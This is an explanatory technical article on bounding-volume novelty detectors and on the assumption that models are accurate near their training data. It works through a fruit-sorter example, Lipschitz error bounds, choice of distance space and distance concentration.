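# Bounding-volume novelty detection and the assumption that models are accurate near their training data

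## What a bounding-volume detector does

A bounding-volume novelty detector is a safety check that runs alongside a predictive model. Its builder treats each of the model's training examples as a point in a space and fits a closed region, the bounding volume, around most of the points. The detector raises an alarm when the point for a new input lies outside this region.

People build these detectors because they expect a model to be accurate on inputs near its training data and unreliable on inputs far from it. This belief, called the closeness assumption, can fail because a model can make errors on inputs near its training data and give correct answers on inputs far from it.

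A trained model is a function with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the function's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples, called the training data. Tax's doctoral thesis, *One-class classification* (Delft, 2001), uses sorting apples and pears as its running example. Each fruit becomes a list of measurements. With two measurements, a fruit is a point on a plane, and the distance between two fruits is the straight-line distance between their points. Tax adds that objects close together in the space should also resemble each other in real life. All such work needs this condition, because distance is uninformative without it.

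Suppose a sorting machine measures width and height, each rescaled to a range of 0 to 10. Its training data are three pears at (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 4), and three apples at (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 3). A simple model subtracts width from height and outputs "pear" if the result is positive and "apple" if negative. It classifies all six correctly, and the largest margin for any pear is 3.

Now somebody puts a small cucumber on the belt, at (0, 7). The model computes 7 − 0 = 7 and outputs "pear", with more than twice the margin of any real pear. The model has applied its rule correctly. The rule cuts the whole plane in two, so every point falls on one side or the other, and points far from the cut get the largest margins. Neural networks behave similarly, and Tax notes that they tend to give high-confidence outputs for objects far from the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier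 Detection Methods* (2021) says that such a model "will not refuse to predict", so it fails without anyone noticing. Researchers are still building new detectors to address this problem, including one for image classifiers by Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, described in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

### The four parts

A bounding-volume detector consists of a space, a shape, a threshold and a response.

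The space is the set of measurements in which the detector computes distance. For the fruit sorter, it is width and height. For a neural network, it is often a feature space made of the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before its output. The shape is the kind of region the builder fits, such as a ball or a box. The shape usually comes with a novelty score, a number that grows as an input lies further from the training data. The threshold, τ, is the highest score the detector accepts, so it flags an input x if the input's score S(x) > τ. The response is what happens after a flag. For instance, the system might withhold the model's answer or pass the input to a person.

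Hussein and Anwar (2025), in *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, describe a detector that can be worked by hand. It averages the training points to find their centre, then scores each point by its distance from that centre. For the six fruits, the average width is 18/6 = 3 and the average height is 18/6 = 3, so the centre is (3, 3). Their distances from it, in the order given above, are 2, 2.24, 1, 1, 2.24 and 2. A threshold of 2.3 gives a circle that contains all six, with the farthest fruits just inside it.

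An ordinary new pear at (3.5, 4) scores 1.12, and the detector accepts it. The cucumber scores √(3² + 4²) = 5. That is above 2.3, so the detector flags it and the machine drops it into a tray for someone to inspect.

The builder could also have chosen 2.1, which would give a tighter circle but leave out (2, 5) and (4, 1), a third of the training set. Leaving out a few training points is often sensible because some may be measurement errors, which is why the definition requires enclosing only *most* of the data.

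### Counting the mistakes

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. If 200 of the 250 objects on the belt come from the orchard that supplied the training fruit, then 80% are in-distribution and 20% are out-of-distribution.

A false alarm is a familiar input that the detector flags. If it flags 10 of the 200 familiar fruits, the false-alarm rate is 10/200 = 5%. A miss is a novel input that the detector accepts. If it accepts 8 of the 50 foreign objects, the miss rate is 8/50 = 16%. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. Enlarging the circle never raises the false-alarm rate and never lowers the miss rate.

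Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three familiar fruits score 0.5, 1.1 and 2.2 and three novel objects score 1.8, 3 and 5, the novel object scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9 ≈ 0.89. AUROC does not depend on how rare novel inputs are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that represent their own uncertainty, therefore also uses AUPRC, which is based on precision and recall and is more informative when novel inputs are rare.

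Authors define "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" differently. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, illustrate one set of distinctions with cats: a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. They then drop the distinctions because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, makes a more practical distinction. Outlier detection is for training data that already contain outliers, while novelty detection assumes clean training data and tests only new inputs.

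### Why enclose the data

A second classifier trained to recognise novel inputs needs examples of both familiar and novel inputs, and the novel examples usually do not exist. Tax gives the example of machine monitoring, where readings from a healthy machine are easy to collect, but a full set of faults "would require the destruction of the machine in all possible ways".

The builder can therefore measure false alarms but not misses. A region that covers the entire space never raises a false alarm, but it also misses every novel object, so builders usually try to keep the region's volume small. The justification assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly over some bounded area. The miss rate is then the region's share of that area. The fruit circle of radius 2.3 covers π × 2.3² ≈ 16.6 of the 100 square units available, so it would miss 16.6% of novel objects. A circle of radius 3 would miss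 28.3%. Among regions with the same false-alarm rate, the smallest therefore has the lowest miss rate, and *Novelty Detection Model Selection Using Volume Estimation* (2005) selects detectors on this basis.

The 16.6% miss rate assumes, for convenience, that novel objects are scattered evenly. If the foreign objects on the belt are mostly plums and peaches of roughly apple size, many will fall inside the circle and the true miss rate will be far higher. Tax concedes that a different boundary may do better when the outliers are not uniform, and that nobody can check this without example outliers.

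A more ambitious approach estimates the full probability density of the data, which is how concentrated familiar inputs are at each point of the space. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as the points where this density is at or below a cut-off. With a cut-off, a closed region can work even when the data have no outer limit. For example, a bell curve extends forever in both directions, but about 95% of its mass lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

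A bounding-volume detector estimates only a boundary around the training data, not the data's density. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, call this "an easier problem" and cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should never solve a problem more general than the one at hand. Their algorithm takes the share of training points that the region should contain and looks for a small region that contains that share. This works even where no density exists, for example when all the points on a plane lie along a line.

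Tax tested the practical difference on vibration readings from a water pump. In one experiment he trained detectors on 64 readings, taken only at the four extreme combinations of speed and load. He tested them on 213 healthy readings from the whole operating range and 687 readings from a damaged pump. A Gaussian density model accepted every reading, including those from the damaged pump. A more flexible density estimate and a nearest-neighbour rule could not cover the gaps between the four clusters. The boundary method, which fits a ball around the data in a transformed space, still performed well.

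That is an advantage when engineers can sample the limits of normal operation but not the typical mix of operating conditions. But Tax found little difference between the methods when training and test data came from the same distribution, and every method did poorly when he trained on a single pump speed.

Reconstruction-based detectors, another family, learn to compress and rebuild familiar inputs and use the rebuilding error as the novelty score. They assume that a system trained on apples and pears will rebuild a cucumber badly. Hussein and Anwar object that these methods typically need a lot of data and careful tuning, and that their boundary is only implicit, which makes it hard to inspect in safety-critical work.

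The families overlap somewhat. Cutting off a Gaussian density at a fixed level leaves an ellipse, which is also a bounding volume. The families differ in how much the builder has to estimate before drawing the boundary.

### Novel inputs and wrong answers

So far, a "mistake" has meant a mistake about where an input came from. A safety engineer cares instead about whether the model's answer is correct. Combining the two gives four cases, and the fruit sorter can produce all four with two more pears.

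| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the volume | Ordinary pear at (3.5, 4); score 1.12; output "pear" | Squat pear at (3.5, 3); score 0.5; output "apple" |
| Outside the volume | Large pear of a new variety at (6, 7); score 5; output "pear" | Cucumber at (0, 7); score 5; output "pear" |

The closeness assumption is that nearly all inputs fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The detector determines only the row, and the other two cells show what can go wrong. The squat pear is closer to the centre than any training fruit, yet the model mislabels it because the line between apples and pears runs through the middle of the circle. The large pear is as far out as the cucumber, but the model labels it correctly.

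Whether an input is novel and whether the model will be wrong about it are therefore separate questions. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes the second one precise by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output equals the true answer, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects every input outside that scope and none within it. Scope depends on the model, so giving the fruit sorter a better rule would move the squat pear to the left-hand column without changing its width, height or novelty score.

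How often the two questions have different answers also depends on what counts as novel. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, in most research a novel input is one from a new class, like the cucumber. A model that can output only "apple" or "pear" is always wrong about such inputs, so a test made up of new classes leaves the bottom-left cell empty. Some researchers also count inputs that look different but belong to a known class, like the large pear. The model may be right or wrong about these, and you can't tell which from their novelty alone.

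The distance score can be a poor guide even to whether an input is out-of-distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors working in a network's feature space conflate being far away with being out-of-distribution, which causes errors that no tuning can remove.

On the second question, *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods optimised for out-of-distribution detection generally did worse at catching a model's errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise treats predicting whether an output is correct as a challenge beyond detecting novelty, although researchers can apply the same scores to both.

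The scores of the four objects in the table give different AUROCs for detecting novelty and detecting error. For novelty, the object outside the volume scores higher than the one inside in all four pairs, so AUROC is 1. For error, the two objects the model gets wrong score 0.5 and 5, and the two it gets right score 1.12 and 5. The object the model gets wrong scores higher in one pair, lower in two and the same in one, which counts as half, so AUROC is 1.5/4 = 0.375, worse than guessing. These cases are hand-picked and don't show how often a real detector would meet them.

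## Why closeness to training data is expected to mean accuracy

The closeness assumption treats cases like the squat pear and the large pear as rare. The reasons for believing this come from statistics, early experiments with neural networks, and a short mathematical argument that bounds a model's error near its training points.

### Early warnings about extrapolation

Statisticians encountered the problem in regression, which fits a formula to data and uses it to predict new cases. Extrapolation means using the formula where there are no data, and it can be hard to spot. Dalhousie University's lecture notes *Leverage* give an example with ten wooden beams. A linear formula predicts each beam's strength from its specific gravity (0.406 to 0.604 in the data) and its moisture content (8.8 to 11.1). A new beam with a specific gravity of 0.42 and a moisture content of 8.8 is within both ranges.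 But most of the light beams in the data are damp, and none is both this light and this dry. Statisticians call a prediction for such a beam hidden extrapolation.

The notes use a quantity called leverage to detect extrapolation. It is defined as h = x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀, where X is the table of training inputs with a column of ones added and x₀ is the new input. Leverage grows with distance from the centre of the data, after allowing for how the measurements vary together. A new case counts as an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest in the data set. Here the largest is 0.604 and the new beam's leverage is 0.86, so the beam is an extrapolation. This rule is already a bounding-volume detector, whose boundary is an ellipse through the training point with the highest leverage.

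Higher leverage is also a reason to expect larger errors. If the linear formula has the right form, the variance of its prediction is hσ², where h is the leverage and σ² is the variance of the noise. This variance is nearly six times as large for the new beam as for the most central beam in the data, whose leverage is 0.148.

Neural networks do not ordinarily report how reliable their outputs are. In *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, a patent first filed in 1991, Kramer, Leonard and Ungar described a network that does. They argued that reliability depends on whether there are training data near the input and on how well the network fits those data. They wrote that an output can't be relied on where there are no nearby data, because training has not taught the network which answer belongs to such an input. This is an early and clear statement of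 half of the closeness assumption, that models are unreliable far from their training data.

Each hidden unit in the network responds most strongly to inputs near its centre and less strongly to inputs farther away. The network uses these responses to estimate the density of the training data around a new input, and it flags the input if the density is too low. It also calculates a confidence interval for each output from the errors on nearby training examples, measured with networks trained without those examples.

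The inventors tried this on a function of one variable, using training inputs sampled between −1 and 1. They set the threshold at the lowest density at any training point, and the network then flagged inputs below −1.1 or above 0.99. When they made the training answers noisier for larger inputs, the confidence interval widened there but the density measure hardly changed. Density depends only on the inputs, so a detector using density alone would have missed the noise. They also trained the network on 114 examples from a simulated chemical reactor. Its intervals contained all the training answers, but this is fairly weak evidence because the network had learned from those examples. The one-variable test is better evidence, but it mainly shows that the density measure identifies the edge of the data. The inventors assumed in their design that errors grow beyond that edge.

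At about the same time, Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, looked for warning signs by applying the reconstruction approach to networks for autonomous driving.

Courrieu tested the link between distance and error more directly in 1994. He took a network's "domain of validity" to be the convex hull of its training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. On a plane, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. He defined an input's exteriority as its distance from the nearest point of the hull, so any input inside the hull has an exteriority of 0. For the six training fruits, the hull is a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 3), (2, 5), (5, 3) and (4, 1). The nearest point of the hull to the cucumber at (0, 7) is the corner (2, 5), so the cucumber's exteriority is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83.

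Pelillo (1996) reports in *A Relaxation Algorithm for Estimating the Domain of Validity* that error rose with exteriority in Courrieu's experiments. Error was typically smaller at low exteriority than at high exteriority, but low exteriority did not guarantee a correct answer. The squat pear at (3.5, 3), for example, has an exteriority of 0 and the wrong label. Pelillo also introduced a new way to calculate exteriority and found it almost perfectly accurate on 1,000 random points around a square, but this tested the distance calculation and did not involve a model's errors. In *Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity*, Adam, Karras and colleagues (2015) later proposed a method that uses interval analysis.

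### Uncertainty and the density of the data

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, asked how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of a network's output. He described a quantitative measure of novelty and demonstrated it on the monitoring of pipelines that carry a mixture of oil, water and gas. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* explains that instruments in such a system pass gamma rays through the pipe, and a network calculates the proportions of the three substances from the readings. The substances can be arranged in many ways inside the pipe, which makes the mixture hard to model from physics, so an arrangement missing from the training data is a real danger. Bishop also conjectured that a network's uncertainty is inversely related to the density of its training data.

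A year later, *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, by Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, provided theory for this conjecture. A Bayesian model starts with a wide range of possible functions and narrows the range as data arrive. Its error bar at an input combines the noise variance in the data with the weight variance, which comes from the remaining uncertainty about the model's weights, its adjustable numbers. For models whose output is linear in their weights, the paper shows that one training point reduces the weight variance at that point below the noise variance. For example, if the noise variance is 1 and the weight variance starts at 100, the weight variance falls to 100/101 ≈ 0.99. Adding more training points never raises it.

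The effect of density is easiest to see in a model that divides its inputs into separate bins. If the starting assumptions have no influence, the weight variance in a bin is the noise variance divided by the number of training points there, so a bin with 100 points has 1/25 of the weight variance of a bin with four. Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with smoother models and a small neural network. If the starting assumptions imply that the output at a distant input is uncorrelated with the output at every training point, the error bar at that input stays as wide as it was before training.

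This result is about as close as theory comes to the intuition behind novelty detection, but it concerns the model's uncertainty, and an uncertain model can still be right. In the linear case, once the noise level is fixed, the error bars depend on where the training inputs are, not on the training outputs. The analysis also ignores the possibility that the model has the wrong form. Williams and colleagues add that the inverse relationship holds at best where data are dense, and that noise dominates the error bar there.

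### A limit on the error near a training point

Another argument needs no probabilities. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of distance moved in its input. Let f be the true function, g the model, x a new input and xᵢ a training input at distance d from it. Suppose the model's error at xᵢ is at most e, and that g and f have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂. Between xᵢ and x, the model's output changes by at most L₁d and the true answer by at most L₂d. At worst they move in opposite directions, so

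|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − f(x)| ≤ e + (L₁ + L₂)d.

With e = 0.1, L₁ = 5, L₂ = 2 and d = 0.2, the error is at most 0.1 + 7 × 0.2 = 1.5. The limit grows quickly with distance:

| Distance from the training point | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7.1 |

If the true answer and the model's output both lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is useless once d reaches 0.9/7 ≈ 0.13. To guarantee an error of at most 0.2, every input must be within 0.1/7 ≈ 0.014 of a training point. On a square with sides of length 1, a regular grid of 2,500 training points achieves this. If each input has ten measurements instead of two, such a grid needs about 3 × 10²⁰ points.

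The limit is often too pessimistic because a good model rises and falls with the true function, so most of the changes cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, therefore replace L₁ + L₂ with the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, which is never larger than the sum. In their one-dimensional example, this constant is 0.1919, the largest training error is 0.1161, and no input is more than 0.3633 from a training point. The error is therefore at most 0.1161 + 0.1919 × 0.3633 ≈ 0.186 everywhere in the region.

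A more distant training point can give a tighter limit on the model's error than the nearest one. If the error's Lipschitz constant is 1, a training point 0.1 away with an error of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.6, while one 0.15 away with an error of 0.1 gives 0.25. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) and *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) both calculate the limit from every training point and keep the smallest.

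Knuth and colleagues use the limit to control robots. They draw a ball around each training point except those where the model did badly, and plan movements only inside the union of the balls, which is a bounding volume with a guarantee. In their tests on a quadrotor and a robot arm, a planner that used the same learned model but ignored the limit could become unsafe.

The guarantee depends on three Lipschitz constants, which have to be estimated. For each one, the method samples pairs of points, finds the steepest slopes between them, and uses the statistics of extreme values to choose a number that exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability. If that probability is 0.95 for each estimate, the guarantee holds with probability of at least 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. Even these probabilities are exact only in the limit of very large samples.

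### The version for classifiers

The argument is different for classifiers because the true label changes abruptly, for example from "apple" to "pear". A classifier's margin m at a training point is the difference between its score there and the score at which its predicted label changes. Moving a distance d from the point changes the score by at most L₁d, so the predicted label stays the same while d < m/L₁. The true label also stays the same up to some distance t from the point. If the classifier is right at the training point, it is right at every input closer to that point than both m/L₁ and t.

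The fruit sorter's score is height minus width, which has a Lipschitz constant of √2 ≈ 1.41. The training pear at (3, 4) has a margin of 1, so the sorter's label is guaranteed to stay "pear" only within a distance of 1/1.41 ≈ 0.71. The squat pear is 1.12 away, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and the sorter labels it "apple". Yet it is well inside the detector's circle, which the builder fitted without regard to the margins. A volume drawn around a whole data set can easily contain points that no guarantee of this kind covers.

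### Five conditions

The argument for trusting a model near its training data works when five conditions hold:

1. The model is right, or nearly right, at the training points.
2. The model's output changes slowly as the input changes.
3. The true answer also changes slowly.
4. The distance measures what matters to the answer.
5. The rule linking inputs to answers has not changed since training.

A builder has most control over the model. Training error is easy to measure, but it only measures agreement with the labels, so a model that reproduces a wrong label is counted as correct. A builder can also limit how fast the model's output changes as the input changes. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, do this by rescaling the weights in parts of their network, which lets them calculate a worst-case error that grows with distance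 from the nearest training data. In a control task with several moving agents, their method reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%. Without such limits, a small change in the input can change the output a lot. Knuth and colleagues cite work in which slight departures from the training data led to very poor predictions of stock prices and power consumption.

Nobody can tell from the model how fast the true answer changes, because that is a fact about the world. Ataei and colleagues assume that the user knows the maximum rate of change, and they measure how much more often errors exceed the error limit when the user sets that rate too low. Training data can show that the rate is too low if two points have answers that differ by more than it allows, but the data can't rule out a sudden change between training points.

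Measurements can leave out something that determines the answer. A wax pear 2 units wide and 5 high is at distance 0 from a real training pear with the same measurements, but the two have different correct answers, and no Lipschitz constant allows different answers at the same point. A less obvious problem is that how unusual an input appears can depend on the formula. When the lecture notes add a squared moisture term to the formula for the wooden beams, its typical error falls from 0.275 to 0.109, but the leverage of the wettest beam rises from 0.42 to 0.77, so the same beam counts as much more unusual.

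Training can also remove information that distance-based checks use. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) examined skin-lesion networks trained to suppress differences between data sources. A distance-based check on such a network may fail to flag inputs from the source that the training targeted, even if it works on unrelated inputs.

The last condition is that the rule that determines the correct label doesn't change over time. Suppose growers introduce a tall, narrow apple that replaces pears at (2, 5). A new fruit there matches a training example exactly, so the sorter labels it "pear", but that label is now wrong. In the formula, e was the error under the old rule, and the builder cannot put a limit on the error under the new rule until somebody collects new labels.

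### Average error and error at a point

Standard machine-learning theory offers a simpler reason to trust a model's average accuracy, but not its accuracy on each input. A model that does well on held-out data will probably do well on average on more data from the same source. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the generalisation error is the expected error over the whole distribution of inputs, and that researchers estimate it with a test set because they can't calculate it exactly.

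A model's average error can be low even if it always fails in one region. If squat pears make up 1% of the crop and the sorter mislabels all of them but nothing else, its error rate is 1%, and every pear it mislabels may be close to a training point. If squat pears make up 20% of next year's crop, the error rate rises to 20%, though each fruit is as close to the training data as before. Kramer and colleagues made a similar point about networks in engineering, where a poor fit in one region may barely affect the overall error.

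*Robustness and Generalization* (2010) calls a learning algorithm robust if its error on a test example is close to its error on a similar training example, and uses that property to derive limits on generalisation error, the average error on new data. But a low average error does not imply robustness at every point. A builder who knows only that a model scored 99% on a test set therefore has good grounds to expect it to be right on most familiar inputs, but much weaker grounds to trust it on any particular one.

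### Why "far means wrong" is a separate claim

The Lipschitz argument supports only half of the closeness assumption. In the earlier example, it limits the error at a distance of 1 to at most 7.1, but the error there could also be 0. Showing that the model must be wrong would require a lower limit above 0, and none of these arguments provides one.

People usually distrust a model's answers far from its training data because models that fit the data equally well can disagree there. Suppose a second fruit sorter outputs "pear" only if height exceeds width by between 0 and 4. It labels all six training fruits correctly, as the original does. But it calls a tall pear at (1, 6) an apple, while the original labels it correctly, and the training data give no reason to prefer either sorter. Both sorters are right about the large pear at (6, 7), even though it is further from the centre. A lack of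 nearby data makes an answer less well supported, but how often such answers are also wrong has to be measured.

Some recent measurements support the assumption. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) found that outputs were most likely to be wrong for inputs far from the training data. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.576 between distance and error, which is substantial but allows many exceptions.

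Distance from the training data can even be a misleading guide to accuracy. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a test with a repeating function, where the training data covered 0.61 of one cycle. For 56.3% of the distant inputs, the repetition mapped the input back to a part of the cycle that the data had covered, so the data and the repeating rule together determined the answer. A formula that included the rule answered these inputs with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Their average distance from the training data was 1.16, compared with 0.82 for the inputs whose answers were not determined. A detector based on distance would therefore tend to reject the inputs that the formula could answer. A network that had not learned the repetition might well get those inputs wrong, even though their distances from the training data would be the same.

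## Choosing the space in which distance is measured

One condition for trusting a model near its training data is that distance measures what matters to the answer. Whether it does depends mainly on the space. A builder can measure distance between raw inputs, hand-designed descriptors, the model's own activations, or the outputs of a separate pretrained encoder, which is a network already trained on broad data to turn inputs into lists of numbers.

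### Four candidate spaces

Raw inputs require no extra work and contain everything the model receives, but much of that may be irrelevant to the answer. The raw input for a photograph is the brightness of every pixel, so moving the camera slightly can change thousands of numbers without changing the object. Li and colleagues argue that a detector needs a coarser description, because every new input differs from the training data somehow and only some differences matter. They imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, in which the average dog breed is 100 times rarer than the average cat breed if dogs and cats are equally common. A detector that scores inputs by the rarity of their breed would rate dogs as far more unusual than cats, and those scores would not help someone detect a new kind of animal, such as a horse.

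Designed descriptors, such as the width and height of a fruit or the amount of each colour in a picture, leave out most of the irrelevant detail. There are usually few of them, and an engineer can see which one caused an alarm. But they miss anything the designer didn't think to measure, such as what the wax pear was made of.

Obtaining the model's activations takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes them anyway, and training has already shaped them to the task. They also suit the Lipschitz argument, because in most classifiers the last layer is a linear function of the activations before it, so a small move in that space changes the outputs only slightly. But the last layer receives only these activations, so if two inputs have the same activations, the model gives them the same answer and the detector gives them the same score. The detector therefore misses errors that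 arise because the model fails to distinguish the two inputs.

Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue for a separate encoder in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, because a network trained only on familiar data may become insensitive to the directions in which novel inputs differ. An encoder pretrained on a large and varied collection of images should be less prone to this, and theirs needed no labels.

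Distances in the encoder's space are less closely tied to the model. Two photographs can be close together in that space and far apart in the model's, so a short distance in the encoder's space puts no limit on how much the model's output changes. An encoder is a natural choice for detecting novel inputs, but a builder who wants to predict errors still has to check that its distances are related to the model's errors.

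### Units and scaling

In any of these spaces, changing the units can change which point is nearest. Suppose a new fruit is at (3.2, 3.2). The nearest training fruit is the pear at (3, 4), at a distance of √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.82, while the apple at (5, 3) is 1.81 away. If widths were recorded in decimetres and heights in centimetres, every width would be divided by 10. The new fruit would then be at (0.32, 3.2), the pear at (0.3, 4) and the apple at (0.5, 3). The pear would be 0.80 away, but the apple would be only 0.27 away, making it the nearest fruit.

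The usual precaution is to divide each measurement by its standard deviation, or to use the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between measurements. This removes the dependence on units, but it treats one standard deviation as equally important in every direction. For example, if familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a novel input 20 from the mean in the wide direction scores 2 after rescaling, while a familiar input 3 from the mean in the narrow direction scores 3. Rescaling therefore ranks the familiar input as farther away, although the novel input was much farther before.

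In real networks, rescaling each direction by how much familiar inputs vary along it can shrink the signs of novelty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) attributes part of one detector's poor performance to this effect, because the signs of novelty were concentrated in directions where familiar inputs also varied a lot. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured variances and correlations of an image classifier's activations with equal scaling in every direction. As they did so, the detector's description of the familiar data got steadily worse, but its ability to detect novel images got steadily better.

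Scores that combine several quantities have a further problem with scale, which Lee and Kang (2026) work out in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. Some detectors score an input as d − αV, where d is its squared distance to the nearest class centre and V is the variance of its squared distances to all the class centres. Multiplying every length by s multiplies d by s² and V by s⁴. With α = 1, an input A with d = 6 and V = 2 scores 4, and an input B with d = 4 and V = 1 scores 3, so A looks more novel. If every length doubles, A scores 24 − 32 = −8 and B scores 16 − 16 = 0, so B looks more novel. A published value of α therefore doesn't carry over to a space with a different scale.

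Lee and Kang use log d − log V instead. Stretching the space shifts every score by the same amount, so the scores stay in the same order. On 16 of 17 image classifiers, this score outperformed the Mahalanobis-based detector it modifies.

### Distance concentration

Adding measurements causes a different difficulty, called distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the nearest and farthest points in a data set become almost equally distant from a query as the number of dimensions grows. Let d be the distance between a random query and a random data point in m dimensions, and let p be any fixed positive number. If the variance of dᵖ divided by the square of its mean goes to 0 as m increases, then for a data set of fixed size and any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most (1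 + ε) times as far from the query as the nearest goes to 1.

Coin tosses show why. Suppose each input is a list of m yes-or-no measurements, coded as 1 and 0, and each is as random as a coin toss. The squared straight-line distance between two inputs is then the number of measurements on which they differ. That number has a mean of m/2 and a variance of m/4, so the variance divided by the squared mean is 1/m, which meets the condition with p = 2. The mean grows much faster than the spread around it:

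| Number of measurements | Differences between two inputs, at least 95% of the time | Longest of these distances divided by the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 8 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 40 to 60 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 468 to 532 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 to 5,100 | 1.02 |

Beyer and colleagues found that the contrast can fade with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. Their result doesn't require independent dimensions. It covers a case where every dimension is correlated with all the others, and one where each new dimension varies less than the last. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reaches the same conclusion when comparing the nearest point with the average point instead of the farthest.

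The theorem compares the distances from one input to many training points, whereas a novelty detector compares the scores of different inputs with a threshold. Concentration can help or hurt a detector. Suppose each familiar input consists of 10,000 independent measurements that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector scores inputs by their distance from the centre. Almost every familiar input then lies close to 100 from the centre, and these distances have a standard deviation of about 0.7. Novel inputs with a standard deviation of 1.1 in every measurement lie at about 110, so the detector catches nearly all of them. But an input that is off by five standard deviations in a single measurement lies at about √10,025 ≈ 100.1, which the detector can't distinguish from familiar inputs. An input of all zeros, an example that Li and colleagues also discuss,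 lies exactly at the centre and gets the most familiar score possible, although no familiar input is near it.

Nearest neighbours can also remain meaningful when distances concentrate. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) treats each observed point as a true position plus random noise in every dimension, and examines whether the point that looks nearest really is nearest. For two candidate points, this depends on the difference between their squared true distances from the input. As the number of dimensions, m, increases, the observed order is almost certain to be right if that difference grows faster than √m, but becomes no better than chance if it grows more slowly.

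Suppose the data have 10,000 dimensions, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in each. One candidate has the same true position as the input, and the other differs from it by 1 in k of the dimensions. Their formula gives a probability of about Φ(k/√(120,000 + 8k)) that the true neighbour is also nearer in the observed data, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This probability is 61% for k = 100, little better than guessing, but 99.7% for k = 1,000, even though the observed distances are then typically about 141 and 145, a contrast of under 3%.

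### Data with few real directions

A more common reply to the concentration result is that real data vary in far fewer directions than they have measurements. Beyer and colleagues give an extreme example in which every dimension repeats the same number, so all points lie on a diagonal line and adding dimensions doesn't change their relative distances. They also exempt data that form tight clusters, provided each query falls inside one of them. That cluster is then clearly nearer to the query than the others are. A good classifier arranges familiar inputs in roughly this way.

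The textbook *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) holds that data which appear high-dimensional lie on or near a surface of few dimensions. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests that this may be why classifiers based on nearest neighbours still work on high-dimensional data. Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether the data have this low-dimensional structure in the output of an image encoder, which consists of 768 numbers. On four data sets, neighbouring points varied in far fewer than 768 directions on average.

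Builders can keep only the principal components, the directions in which the familiar data vary most. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), on systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, compares several shapes fitted in this way across 16 subject areas. Balls used an average of 7 components and classified 90.9% of inputs correctly as familiar or novel. Cubes reached 90.2% with 6, and rectangles 88.0% with 4. Logistic regression, which needs examples of both familiar and novel inputs, reached 95.1% but used 140 components. The simple volumes did well, but the gap of more than four points between balls and logistic regression suggests that the discarded directions held useful information.

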